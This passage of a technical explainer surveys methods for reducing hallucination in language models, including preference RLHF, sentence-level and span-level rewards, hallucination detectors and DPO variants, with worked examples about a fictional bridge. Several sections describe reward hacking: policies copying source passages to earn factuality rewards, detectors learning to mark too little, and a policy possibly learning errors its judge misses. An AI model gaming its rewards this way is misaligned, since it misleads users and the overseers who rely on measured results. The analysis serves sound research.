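(The 17.2% differs from the 21% in the paper, and neither document explains why.)

On tasks with a source, SFT accounted for all of the improvement, and RLHF then more than doubled the hallucination rate. In the debate over Goldberg's essay, one reader replied that this increase occurred only in the largest model. If so, and if the three sizes count equally, RLHF would have to have raised that model's rate by about 28 percentage points, which seems large.

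The pattern is reversed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. SFT didn't help, and RLHF doubled the score. This fits the formula for the optimum. A model trained on both a popular myth and its refutation gives each a substantial probability, so a reward can shift probability from the myth to the refutation. However, the smallest InstructGPT model (1.3 billion parameters) did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

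RLHF increased hallucination on the easier task, where annotators could check the source, possibly because the SFT models wrote less. A shorter summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. In a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues noted that the SFT model's continuations were the least preferred and suggested that they might be very short or degenerate. If annotators preferred fuller answers, the reward model would have pushed the policy to write more, and the source would not have supported some of the additions.

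The annotators' instructions may matter more. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The evaluators also recorded a yes/no hallucination label for each answer, but the reward model's loss uses only the rankings. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to the largest SFT model about 73% of the time, so RLHF worked well by the standard it was trained on.

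The requests gave the reward model little training in judging truth. Nearly 46% were for open-ended writing and another 11% for brainstorming, where an annotator mostly judges style and relevance. Summarization, questions about a supplied text, and extraction together made up less than 9%. Because of the cost, most comparisons had only one annotator each.

### Giving raters and reward models the evidence

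Several later projects changed what information the annotators or the reward model had. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web and quoted passages to support its answers, and annotators saw these quotations when they compared pairs of answers. The reward model therefore learned from the judgments of people who could check a claim without searching for themselves. The strongest version of WebGPT used best-of-n to select its answers.

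DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) also attached quotations to its answers, and its raters judged whether an answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The system declined to answer if even the best of several answers scored below a threshold on the reward model. Raising the threshold produced fewer answers, but a larger share of them were good. The developer can change this threshold after training, whereas changing a penalty in the reward requires retraining the policy.

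Quoted evidence makes annotators faster and probably more consistent, but their labels then measure faithfulness to the quoted text rather than factuality. If WebGPT accurately quoted a web page that wrongly credits Ada Lorne with the Harwick Bridge, a rater could reasonably approve the answer. The policy also chooses which passages to quote, so training may reward it for finding text that supports an answer it would have given anyway.

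OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes preference data collected to reduce hallucination. For questions without a source, OpenAI gathered ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and had people label comparisons for the reward model. For tasks with a source, GPT-4 listed the hallucinations in an answer and rewrote it without them, and the two versions became a training pair. Like human corrections, these pairs isolate the error, but they include only errors that GPT-4 could find. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on factual tests, but it also had a stronger base model, so the improvement can't be credited to the new data alone.

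LLaVA-RLHF, the project on questions about images, let its reward model read factual text about the image, such as a caption, when scoring an answer. Suppose the policy describes three dogs in a photograph of two. A reward model that misreads the photograph in the same way would approve the answer, but one that can read "two dogs" in the caption has a chance to catch the error. The policy never sees the caption, so it still has to learn to describe the image from the image itself. This works only where people have already written accurate captions, and only for details that the captions mention.

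### Why the results conflict

In at least one experiment, training on human preferences made models less truthful. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four small open models, with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. The models' accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, with four or five options per question, fell by 25% on average.

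The 25% drop in truthfulness is almost certainly relative, so a model that began with 40% of its answers right would have ended with about 30%. On a test of ethics, the paper reports a 31% improvement for an error rate that fell from 56.8% to about 39%, which is a 31% fall only in relative terms. The caption to the results also says that truthfulness "slightly decreases", which fits a relative drop better than a loss of 25 percentage points.

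Most of the loss came during SFT, before any reward model was involved. The SFT examples were the answers people had preferred from pairs written by a language model. A preferred answer can still be false, and SFT teaches the model to reproduce its errors. Li and colleagues give this explanation for a small rise in toxic language at the same stage, and it seems just as plausible for falsehoods. The result is therefore a better argument against imitating preferred answers than against reward models.

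The test was also a rough one for such small models because they had to repeat the correct option in full. One sample output in the paper starts with the number of the right option but continues with the text of a wrong one. Changes in how well a model copies an option could account for some of the drop.

Liu and colleagues report the opposite result for Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, whose TruthfulQA score rose from 43.6 to 57.5 after preference training. Zephyr's training method needs no separate reward model, but it is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF, and Li and colleagues found a decline with both methods. The preference data may explain more of the contrast. Zephyr's data came from UltraFeedback, which an AI system rated, while the Anthropic conversations have crowdworkers' general preferences. This is only a guess, because the base models and the form of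 the test may differ too.

Zephyr's score on TruthfulQA rose, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 36.5 to 12.7. When Liu and colleagues retrained it with the penalty β doubled to 0.2, it kept most of its gain on TruthfulQA, scoring 54.7, and its mathematics score recovered to 30.0. Two teams using the same labels but different values of β could therefore reach quite different conclusions about preference training.

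The measures of factuality also test different things. TruthfulQA mostly tests misconceptions, while a biography requires dozens of particular facts, many of which the model never learned. Lin and colleagues, whose FLAME method has the model supply its own factual training text, found that the usual sequence of SFT and reinforcement learning doesn't make models more accurate and often leads them to state more false facts. The same training may well make a model better at rejecting myths and worse at writing biographies.

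Scoring whole answers has another weakness when the answers are long, and better-informed raters wouldn't fix it. A single score, like a yes/no label, doesn't show which sentence is false, so the policy has to learn this from many scored answers that also differ in other ways. Wu and colleagues compared their finer-grained rewards against a baseline of this kind of preference RLHF.

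## Rewards for each sentence or marked span

When an answer about the Harwick Bridge gets a low score because it names Ada Lorne, the training algorithm has to determine which words to make less probable. A single score for the whole answer doesn't identify those words, but a score for each sentence narrows the search to the four words of the sentence that names her.

### Which sentence gets the blame

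PPO assigns credit and blame within an answer with the help of a second network, the value model, which predicts at each point how much reward is still to come. The algorithm then compares what happened at each step with the prediction:

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and Vₜ and Vₜ₊₁ are the value model's predictions before and after that step. The factor γ can shrink later rewards but is 1 in this example. The result is called the advantage of the step. Training makes the tokens in a step more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

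Each sentence of the bridge answer is one step, which earns +0.5 if the sentence is true and −0.5 if it is false. A value model that expects every sentence to be true predicts a remaining reward of 1.5 at the start, 1.0 after one sentence and 0.5 after two. The table compares this with giving the sum of the three sentence rewards, 0.5, as a single reward at the end, with a value model that predicts 1.5 throughout.

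| Sentence | Advantage with sentence rewards | Advantage with one final reward |
|---|---|---|
| The Harwick Bridge opened in 1932. | 0.5 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 0 | 0 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 |
| Ada Lorne designed it. | −0.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 = −1 | 0 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 |
| It has two lanes. | 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 + 0 − 1.5 = −1 |

Sentence rewards penalize only the false sentence, whereas the single reward penalizes the true sentence about the lanes because it comes last.

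PPO can also pass some of the blame back to earlier steps, using

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ is between 0 and 1. The table shows the case λ = 0. At λ = 1, the single reward gives all three sentences −1, so training discourages the date and the lanes as much as the designer. Sentence rewards give −1 to the first two sentences and 0 to the last. The true opening sentence now shares the blame, which is sometimes fair, since an early sentence can steer a model towards a detail it doesn't know.

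In real training, each step is one token, and a penalty shrinks by a factor of λ for each token it is passed back. Over 100 tokens, a penalty keeps 37% of its size at λ = 0.99 but less than 1% at λ = 0.95. Wu and colleagues tried several values and found that 0.99 worked best for a single preference reward and 0.95 for their finer rewards. This may be because a reward at the end has to be passed back over more tokens.

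A better value model would also help. If it had learned that answers naming Ada Lorne end with a low total, its prediction would drop from 1.5 to 0.5 after the second sentence, and that sentence would receive the −1 even with only one final reward. But the value model would have to learn to recognize false sentences from whole-answer scores alone. Penalties given to the wrong sentence also average out over many answers, because the sentence about the lanes will appear in good answers too. Sentence rewards therefore mainly reduce the number of training examples needed.

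Wu and colleagues tested this on toxic language, where they could change the timing of the reward without changing how toxicity was scored. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue web text without becoming offensive, and used an existing program, Perspective, to rate toxicity from 0 to 1. In one version, the model received a single reward for the finished text, equal to 1 minus its toxicity. In the other, it received a reward for each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity since the previous sentence, so a sentence that made the text more toxic got a negative reward. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant.

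The highest toxicity among four continuations averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. With sentence rewards, toxicity also fell faster during training and the text stayed more fluent. The reward may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers tuned each version separately and the sentence version had a weaker KL penalty (0.1 instead of 0.3). This is still the most direct evidence that placing rewards more precisely helps, although the experiment measured toxicity rather than factual errors.

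### Three reward models for three kinds of error

People have to provide the sentence rewards for factual errors. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a small model by current standards, on 1,000 human-written answers. Workers then marked the errors in the model's answers to about 2,800 other questions, one answer per question, which cost the same as having them compare answers. The researchers trained three reward models on these labels and, for comparison, a fourth on overall preferences.

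| Reward model | What it scores | Weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 0.3 | 69.6% |
| False or unverifiable facts | Each sentence | 0.5 | 77.8% |
| Missing information | The whole answer | 0.3 | 70.9% of pairs |
| Overall preference (comparison only) | The whole answer | Not applicable | 57.2% of pairs |

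The relevance and factuality models give +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for one with an error. The reward for token t combines all three models with the KL penalty:

rₜ = Σₖ wₖRₖ,ₜ − β ln(πₜ / π₀,ₜ)

Rₖ,ₜ is the score from reward model k if token t ends a segment that the model judges, and zero otherwise. The model's weight is wₖ, and πₜ and π₀,ₜ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to token t. At the end of "Ada Lorne designed it", the factuality model contributes −0.5 and the relevance model +0.3, for a total of −0.2 before the penalty. For "Tom Reyes designed it", the total would be 0.8.

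The factuality model's training data left out sentences that workers had marked only as irrelevant, because nobody had checked whether they were true. The completeness model used the workers' corrections. A program matched each part of a corrected answer to the passage sentence it drew on, then ranked new answers by how well they covered the same passage sentences. This produced 6,821 pairs without further human comparisons.

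The model's accuracy on facts was 77.8%. About 68% of the sentences in the training data had no factual error, so a program that approved everything would be right about 68% of the time on similar text. Together with the model's F1 of 0.675, these figures imply that it caught about 72% of false sentences and wrongly flagged about 20% of true ones. A true sentence would then earn about 0.3 on average instead of 0.5, and a false one about −0.2 instead of −0.5. True sentences would still earn more on average, but the gap would be roughly half what it would be with perfect detection.

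The preference model did little better than chance. Wu and colleagues think this is because overall comparisons of long answers are ambiguous, and their workers did agree less on them. The problem is probably smaller than the contrast with the completeness model suggests, because a program built the completeness pairs by a fixed rule, which is easier to learn than people's choices. The preference model's low accuracy also means that the baseline was weak. InstructGPT's reward models, trained on far more data, predicted about 70% of annotators' choices.

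### What the finer rewards achieved

On the test questions, the factuality model classified as factual 74.9% of the sentences written by the starting model, 78.1% after preference RLHF and 81.6% after training with the three finer rewards. By this measure, the finer rewards reduced the share of false sentences by about a quarter, twice the reduction from preference RLHF. But the measure favours the model trained with finer rewards, because that training optimised for it directly.

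The human evaluation doesn't have this problem. Workers marked errors in answers to 200 test questions and found the fewest factual errors after training with the finer rewards. Preference RLHF also greatly reduced factual errors, but it made the answers more irrelevant or repetitive than before. When workers compared the two methods for completeness, they preferred the finer rewards in 19.5% of cases and preference RLHF in 9.5%, and called the rest ties.

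When asked about overall quality, the workers preferred the answers from the model trained with finer rewards on 61 questions (30.5%) and those from the model trained with preference RLHF on 49 (24.5%), a gap that chance could easily produce. They found the finer-reward model's answers more accurate and complete, but didn't clearly prefer them overall.

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned T5-large on human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions. This took much more of the annotators' time, yet the factuality model rated only 75.6% of the resulting model's sentences as factual, barely more than for the starting model. One reason may be that the people who wrote the answers saw partly different passages from those the model received. Some of their statements would then lack support in the model's passages, as happened with the doctors' summaries.

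### Longer answers and copied passages

A reward for each true sentence also encourages the model to write more of them. A developer can limit this by adding other rewards, but then has to balance them. Wu and colleagues showed how much the balance matters by removing one reward model at a time.

| Rewards used | Relevant parts | Factual sentences | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
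| None (starting model) | 51% | 74% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 52% | 83% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 25% | 77% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 72% | 64% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 57% | 80% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied large parts of the passages, and its answers approached the 200-token limit. Without the factuality reward, the policy was trained only for relevance and completeness. It answered the question directly but ignored the passages, and it hallucinated more than before reinforcement learning.

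With these weights, the policy can raise its reward by copying true but irrelevant sentences from a passage. A sentence with no commas earns 0.5 for being factual and loses 0.3 for being irrelevant, a net gain of 0.2. A sentence with one comma counts as two irrelevant parts, so it loses 0.1 overall. If the developer lowers the relevance weight to 0.2, even the sentence with a comma brings a net gain.

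The results fit this arithmetic. With a relevance weight of 0.4, answers averaged 75 tokens and 76% of sentences passed the factuality check. With a weight of 0.2, answers averaged 110 tokens and 86% of sentences passed. The policy appeared more factual when it took more from the passages.

One of their sample outputs answers the question of when the Rams, an American football team, moved to St. Louis. It describes the team, its founding in Cleveland in 1936 and its move to Los Angeles in 1946 before giving the year, whereas ChatGPT gave the year in one sentence. Nearly all of the longer answer comes word for word from a passage.

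The factuality model's mistakes strengthen the incentive to copy. In a sample of 20, they often involved sentences that heavily rephrased a passage, so copying is the safest way to earn the reward. Copying prevents hallucination when the passage is right, and some users may accept the duller answers. But it doesn't teach the policy to state facts correctly in its own words.

### RAGTruth and its marked spans

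Wu and colleagues had labels for one small model, T5-large, on one kind of question. They chose not to score ChatGPT's answers with their reward models because these were trained on T5-large's errors and might not recognize ChatGPT's. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides span labels on a wider range of text. Six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, each responded to the same 2,965 requests, producing 17,790 answers. The models had to answer everyday questions from three web passages, summarize news articles, and describe restaurants and bars from a table of facts and customer reviews.

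The annotators had degrees in subjects such as English or communications and earned $25 an hour. They saw the source and all six answers on one page. They marked every unsupported passage and decided whether it contradicted the source or added something to it, and whether the error was evident or subtle. For example, they marked an evident conflict in one answer, which said that 3D ultrasounds give the best pictures between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy. The source gave weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures and mentioned weeks 20 to 32 only as the period in which to have the scan.

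Two people labelled each answer, and a third reviewed it if their marks differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of whole answers and 78.8% of spans. They found hallucinations in 43% of the answers and marked 14,289 spans in total. The share of answers with hallucinations ranged from 14% for GPT-4 to 66% for Mistral-7B.

These labels measure faithfulness to the source. If an answer says that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source doesn't mention it, annotators mark the claim even if it's probably true. Niu and colleagues added a separate flag for such claims, so a developer who cares only about factuality can exclude them.

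They also showed that a model trained on these labels can reduce hallucination without changing the models that write the answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to detect hallucinated spans, then used it to choose between an answer from Llama 2 7B and one from Mistral-7B. Choosing at random gave a hallucinated answer 52.4% of the time, and choosing the answer with fewer detected spans lowered this to 41.1%. When they accepted only answers with no detected spans, the rate fell to 19.3%, but 122 of the 450 requests got no answer. The figures imply that nearly all of those 122 would otherwise have received a hallucinated answer.

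### Teaching a model to find the spans

To use span labels as a reward, a developer needs a model that can mark spans in new answers. In *HARPO*, a method from Huawei, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on RAGTruth with reinforcement learning. Part of its reward was span-F1, which measures how well its marks overlap with the annotators':

span-F1 = 2 × (characters both marked) / (characters the model marked + characters the annotators marked)

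If the annotators marked "Ada Lorne" and the model marks the whole sentence, the score is 2 × 9 / (22 + 9), or 0.58. If the model marks only "Ada", the score is 0.5. If it marks the date instead, the score is zero.

The model first classifies whether the answer contains a hallucination. Its reward is 1 for a response in the right format, plus the span-F1 if the classification is correct. Yu and colleagues also trained a version rewarded only for format and classification, which shows how much the span labels contributed.

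Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOPO* that span-F1 is an unstable reward for short errors. When a marked span has only a few words, a one-token error can cut the reward from 1.0 to 0.2. They add that RL4HS, an earlier detector trained with this reward, needed a correction because the rewards were unbalanced. Marking nothing in a clean answer gets the full reward, while marking a real error usually gets only part of it, so a model can learn to mark too little. Their results with standard reinforcement learning fit this explanation. Compared with SFT, the share of marked text that was hallucinated rose from 57.5% to 66.4%, but the share of hallucinated text that the model marked fell from 59.9% to 55.1%.

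*SOPO* is their attempt to improve on this. When the detector, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, does badly on an example, a larger model comments on its reasoning and asks a guiding question without revealing the labels. The detector then tries again, and every extra attempt lowers its reward. The exchange ends once the detector's span-F1 passes a threshold, such as 0.6. Stopping there is meant to keep the detector from fitting the annotators' mistakes too closely.

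The table compares several detectors on RAGTruth's test set, with F1 multiplied by 100.

| Detector | Source | F1, whole answers | F1, spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | Niu and colleagues | 63.4 | 28.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | Niu and colleagues | 78.7 | 52.7 |
| HARPO's reward model, verdict reward only | Yu and colleagues | 77.4 | 44.4 |
| HARPO's reward model, verdict and span rewards | Yu and colleagues | 78.1 | 50.4 |
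| GPT-5, prompted | Dong and colleagues | Not given | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT only | Dong and colleagues | 84.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, SOPO | Dong and colleagues | 84.8 | 63.3 |

Span rewards made both reward-trained detectors better at locating errors but hardly better at telling whether an answer contained one. HARPO's reward model was no better than the Llama detector from two years earlier, although it was at a disadvantage because its training data left out the restaurant descriptions.

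GPT-5 marked 71% of the text that the annotators had marked, so its low score doesn't necessarily mean that it can't detect the errors. But the annotators had left 69% of the text it marked unmarked. Some of that text must be false alarms, and some may be errors the annotators missed or longer marks for the same errors. Either way, a developer who used GPT-5 as a reward model would penalize a lot of text that the annotators had left unmarked.

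*SHAM-Bench* (2026) is a broader test that also includes translations and biographies. There, GPT-5-mini reached a span-F1 of 0.498 when it reasoned before answering and 0.425 when it didn't. Reasoning helped Qwen3-4B most on examples with no hallucinations, raising its average score from 0.13 to 0.67, because without reasoning the model kept marking correct statements. But reasoning makes every reward slower to compute. Wu and colleagues' small reward models added only about 1% to training time on the question-answering task, whereas HARPO's reward model has to write out its judgment of every answer. Yu and colleagues list the extra computation among its drawbacks.

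### Training a policy on detected spans

HARPO uses its reward model to train a policy to be faithful and write well, but these aims conflict. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to write well, the share of its summaries with detected hallucinations rose from 7.3% to 24.3%. Training it only to avoid hallucination reduced that share to 0.7%, but its creative-writing score dropped from 17.0 to 9.7 and its answers quickly became shorter.

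Averaging the hallucination reward and the writing score can give a well-written answer with a hallucination almost the same reward as a correct but dull one. The hallucination reward is 1 if the reward model detects no spans, and otherwise minus the fraction of the text inside the detected spans. "Ada Lorne" makes up 9 of the 75 characters in the bridge answer, so that answer gets −0.12. With the full writing score of 1, its average is 0.44. A correct but dull answer with a writing score of 0 averages 0.5.

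HARPO therefore adds the writing score only if the reward model finds no hallucination. The beautiful answer then gets −0.12, while an answer with no detected hallucination gets 1 plus its writing score. HARPO also reduces the share of creative writing in the training requests from 95% at the start to 5% at the end.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Summaries with detected hallucinations | Answers to questions with detected hallucinations | Creative writing | General requests |
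|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 3.3% | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Hallucination reward only | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing reward only | 24.3% | 2.7% | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.7% | 0.9% | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 1.0% | 27.5 | 12.4 |

HARPO reduced the number of summaries with detected hallucinations from 61 to 9 out of 831, and the policy wrote better than before. Much of the benefit may come from the order of the training data. When Yu and colleagues kept HARPO's reward but shuffled the requests, 4.1% of summaries had detected hallucinations, slightly more than with the simple average. When they reversed the order and ended with creative writing, the rate was 9.6%, higher than before training. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

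Although the reward model marks individual spans, the policy gets only one reward per answer. HARPO uses GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no value model. GRPO samples several answers to the same request, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and applies the difference, after scaling, to every token in that answer. Suppose three answers about the bridge name Tom Reyes and earn 1 each, ignoring any reward for writing, and one names Ada Lorne and gets −0.12. The average is 0.72. Before scaling, every token in the false answer gets −0.84, including those in the correct date, and every token in the others gets +0.28.

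If all four answers open with the same sentence about 1932, the pushes on that sentence cancel out (3 × 0.28 − 0.84 = 0), and training affects only the part where the answers differ. Real answers seldom match so closely, so some of the penalty for a partly false answer falls on its true sentences. Penalizing only the marked words would avoid this, and researchers have trained policies directly on marked segments, for example with M-HalDetect, a set of labelled image descriptions.

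The larger doubt about HARPO's results is that the same reward model trained the policy and judged its summaries, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. It detected only 61% of the hallucinated summaries in RAGTruth's test set. If the policy learned to make the kinds of error that the reward model misses, the measured hallucination rate would fall without the summaries becoming more faithful. Wu and colleagues used a much smaller and older model, but they had people mark the errors in its final answers, so their study is the stronger evidence that labels on parts of an answer reduce hallucination.

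## Preference training without a separate reward model

Wu and colleagues had to train three reward models before training the policy, and their factuality model missed more than a quarter of the false sentences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on annotators' preference pairs with a single loss, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives that loss from the same objective that RLHF optimizes.

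### From the RLHF optimum to a loss

Under the RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x). Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

Anyone who had the optimal policy could therefore work out the reward, apart from Z(x), which is far too expensive to calculate. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request. Both rewards contain the same Z(x), so it cancels. With the policy being trained, π, in place of π*, the loss for one pair is

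L = −ln σ( β ln(π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)) − β ln(π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)) )

where y_w is the answer the annotator chose and y_l the one they rejected. Each of the two terms is an implied reward, which is positive if the answer has become more probable than it was under the starting model.

In the earlier example with two possible answers and β at 0.5, RLHF raised the probability of the true answer from 0.4 to 0.83 and lowered that of the false one from 0.6 to 0.17. The implied rewards are 0.37 and −0.63, which differ by 1, as the original rewards did.

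Each training step raises the log probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is weighted by how badly the policy ranks the pair. The weight starts at 0.5 because the policy is identical to the starting model. It falls to 0.05 if the chosen answer leads by 3 and rises to 0.95 if it trails by 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

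DPO needs only the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model, and the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO in tests of sentiment, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Those tests didn't measure factual accuracy, and DPO can't detect when an annotator has chosen a false answer.

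### Why corrected pairs give a cleaner signal

The log probability a model gives an answer is the sum of the log probabilities it gives the answer's tokens. The two versions of the Harwick Bridge answer begin with the same sentence, so the terms for that sentence cancel out of the loss. The versions first differ at the designer's name, where training makes "Tom" more probable and "Ada" less. The later words are the same in both versions but follow different text, so their terms cancel only approximately.

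Now suppose the annotator had instead preferred "Tom Reyes designed the Harwick Bridge, which opened in 1932 and has two lanes." The two answers now differ from the first token, so training also favours one long sentence over three short ones. Incidental differences like this average out over enough varied pairs. But if annotators usually prefer the longer answer, the policy learns to write longer answers.

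*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference between two answers as the sum of three parts. The first is what people really prefer, such as accuracy. The second is any superficial habit that happens to go with it, which can lead to reward hacking. The third is random variation in wording, which does no lasting harm but increases the amount of data needed.

Two descriptions of a photographed clock tower illustrate the problem. One gave the time as 11:50, the other as 11:20, and each contained other errors. An annotator choosing between them would have to weigh one set of errors against the other, and the preferred description would still give the wrong time. An annotator correcting either description would change the time to 15:26.

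*DCRM* (2025) turns this idea into a measure for choosing pairs. It compares the difference in reward between two answers with their total difference, which includes the number of tokens an editor would have to change. The paper hypothesizes that training works better when useful differences make up a large share of the total. Translation agencies already produce pairs of this kind when they edit machine translations. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) used such edits as preference data and found that the base model had no strong preference between the edited and unedited versions before training.

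Near-identical pairs also carry a risk, because DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. Suppose the rejected name, "Ada", falls from 90% to 9% and the preferred name, "Tom", falls from 5% to 2%. The loss improves because "Ada" has fallen tenfold and "Tom" only 2.5-fold. But 89% of the probability now goes to other words, and if those are other names, the policy has replaced one hallucination with another.

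The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, warns that DPO can make the preferred answer less probable, especially when the two answers barely differ. An analysis cited in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO's updates favour lowering the probability of the rejected answer over raising that of the preferred one. The variant DPO-Positive adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was under the starting model. According to the Bielik report, this works better than plain DPO on pairs of answers that differ by only a few edits. A developer who trains on corrections should at least track the probability of the corrected answers, since the loss alone won't show whether it has fallen.

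### RLHF-V: 1,400 corrected image descriptions

Yu, Yao and colleagues tested corrected pairs on Muffin, an open model that answers questions about images. Annotators corrected about 1,400 of its answers, changing an average of 2.65 segments per answer. The corrected answers averaged 64 words. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Most of the rest concerned attributes and actions.

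Plain DPO adds up the log probabilities of all tokens equally. RLHF-V replaces the sum with a weighted average:

ln π(y | x) → (1/N) × [ Σ ln p(unchanged tokens) + γ × Σ ln p(corrected tokens) ]

N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. In an answer with 20 unchanged tokens and 2 corrected ones, the corrected tokens carry 2/22 of the weight, or 9%, if all tokens count equally. With γ = 5, the value used in the experiments, they carry 10/30, or 33%.

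The share of descriptions with hallucinated objects fell from 50.5% to 12.2% on Object HalBench. The test covers 300 photographs in which people had labelled the common objects. ChatGPT lists the objects that a description mentions, and a program compares them with the labels. The test checks only which objects are mentioned, so a description that misreads a clock or puts flags on the wrong side can still pass.

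Human annotators caught more kinds of error and found a smaller improvement. Across answers to 146 requests, the share with at least one hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%.

The paper's abstract gives another figure, a 34.8% reduction with 1,400 labelled examples. This is a relative reduction and covers only hallucinated objects in the human evaluation, which fell from 33.6% to 21.9% of answers. The relative reduction for hallucinations of any kind is 26%.

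Besides training Muffin on the corrections, Yu, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned it on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images with short human answers, and stopped cropping the training images at random, because cropping can remove an object that the text mentions. Their ablation, which compares versions of the training with parts left out, helps separate the effects of these changes.

| Training | Any hallucination | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
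|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin before the changes | 74.7% | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% |
| VQAv2 only | 65.1% | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| VQAv2 and corrections, plain DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| VQAv2 and corrections, γ = 5 | 55.5% | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% |

Training on VQAv2 produced half of the overall improvement, 9.6 of 19.2 percentage points. Corrections with plain DPO added 7.6 points, and the extra weight on corrected tokens (γ) added 2.0, which is only three answers out of 146. The evidence for γ is therefore weak, particularly as errors about numbers were slightly more common with it. The corrections have much stronger support, because training on VQAv2 didn't reduce hallucinated objects at all and the 34.8% reduction can therefore be attributed to them.

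The model remained about as useful by most measures. Its score for informative answers rose from 33.4 to 40.0 on one test, while its score for detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 on another. On Object HalBench, it gave slightly fewer faulty descriptions than GPT-4V, OpenAI's image model of 2023, but GPT-4V mentioned about twice as many objects per answer. Their error rates per object mentioned were almost equal (7.5% for the model and 7.3% for GPT-4V).

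Yu, Yao and colleagues also compared corrections with ordinary preference labels by replacing their data with 2,200 preferences about hallucination from the LLaVA-RLHF project. About 200 corrections brought the hallucination rate as low as all 2,200 preferences did. At the $1.65 per correction that Wu and colleagues paid and the $0.30 per preference that LLaVA-RLHF paid, the corrections would cost $330 and the preferences $660. But the annotators had corrected Muffin's own answers, while the preferences presumably concerned another model's answers, so the form of the label may not explain the whole advantage.

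Training on a stronger model's descriptions had the opposite effect. In an appendix to *RLHF-V* (2023), the researchers fine-tuned their model on 1,200 long descriptions written by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its answers with hallucinations rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. They suggest that it learned to supply details it couldn't recognize reliably, which resembles Schulman's argument about training a model on facts it doesn't know.

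### M-HalDetect: marked segments without pairs

Marking errors takes annotators less work than correcting them, and DPO can also use marks alone. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, built M-HalDetect from 16,000 descriptions of 4,000 photographs, written by the open model InstructBLIP. Ten annotators divided each description into segments and labelled them accurate, inaccurate, "analysis" (subjective comment, such as a remark about a city's vibrancy) or, as a last resort, "unsure". Words they left unmarked counted as accurate, which saved time but meant that any error they overlooked was labelled accurate.

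The researchers, who worked at Scale AI, adapted DPO to these labels. For each segment, let

ρ = ln( π(segment | everything before it) / π₀(segment | everything before it) )

The loss is −ln σ(βρ) for an accurate segment and −ln σ(−βρ) for an inaccurate one. Training on the original bridge answer, with no second answer for comparison, would make "Ada Lorne" less probable and the two true sentences more probable.

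Yu, Yao and colleagues object that such labels don't show what the model should have written instead. Training can make "Ada Lorne" less probable but doesn't teach the policy to write "Tom Reyes". The objection is fair, but it matters less when the request includes an image or a source from which the policy can get the right detail.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained a reward model on the same labels and used it for best-of-n, picking the description with the best average score per sentence. A version of the reward model with only two classes gave very high scores to subjective comments, so best-of-n would have favoured descriptions with little information about the picture. The researchers therefore kept a separate "analysis" class for these comments.

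Human annotators then judged descriptions of 50 new photographs. The table gives the share of words that were accurate, leaving out analysis.

| Method | Accurate words | Reduction in hallucination | Descriptions generated per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, most probable token each time | 71% | Not applicable | 1 |
| Fine-grained DPO, most probable token each time | 83% | 41% | 1 |
| Fine-grained DPO, random sampling | 75% | 14% | 1 |
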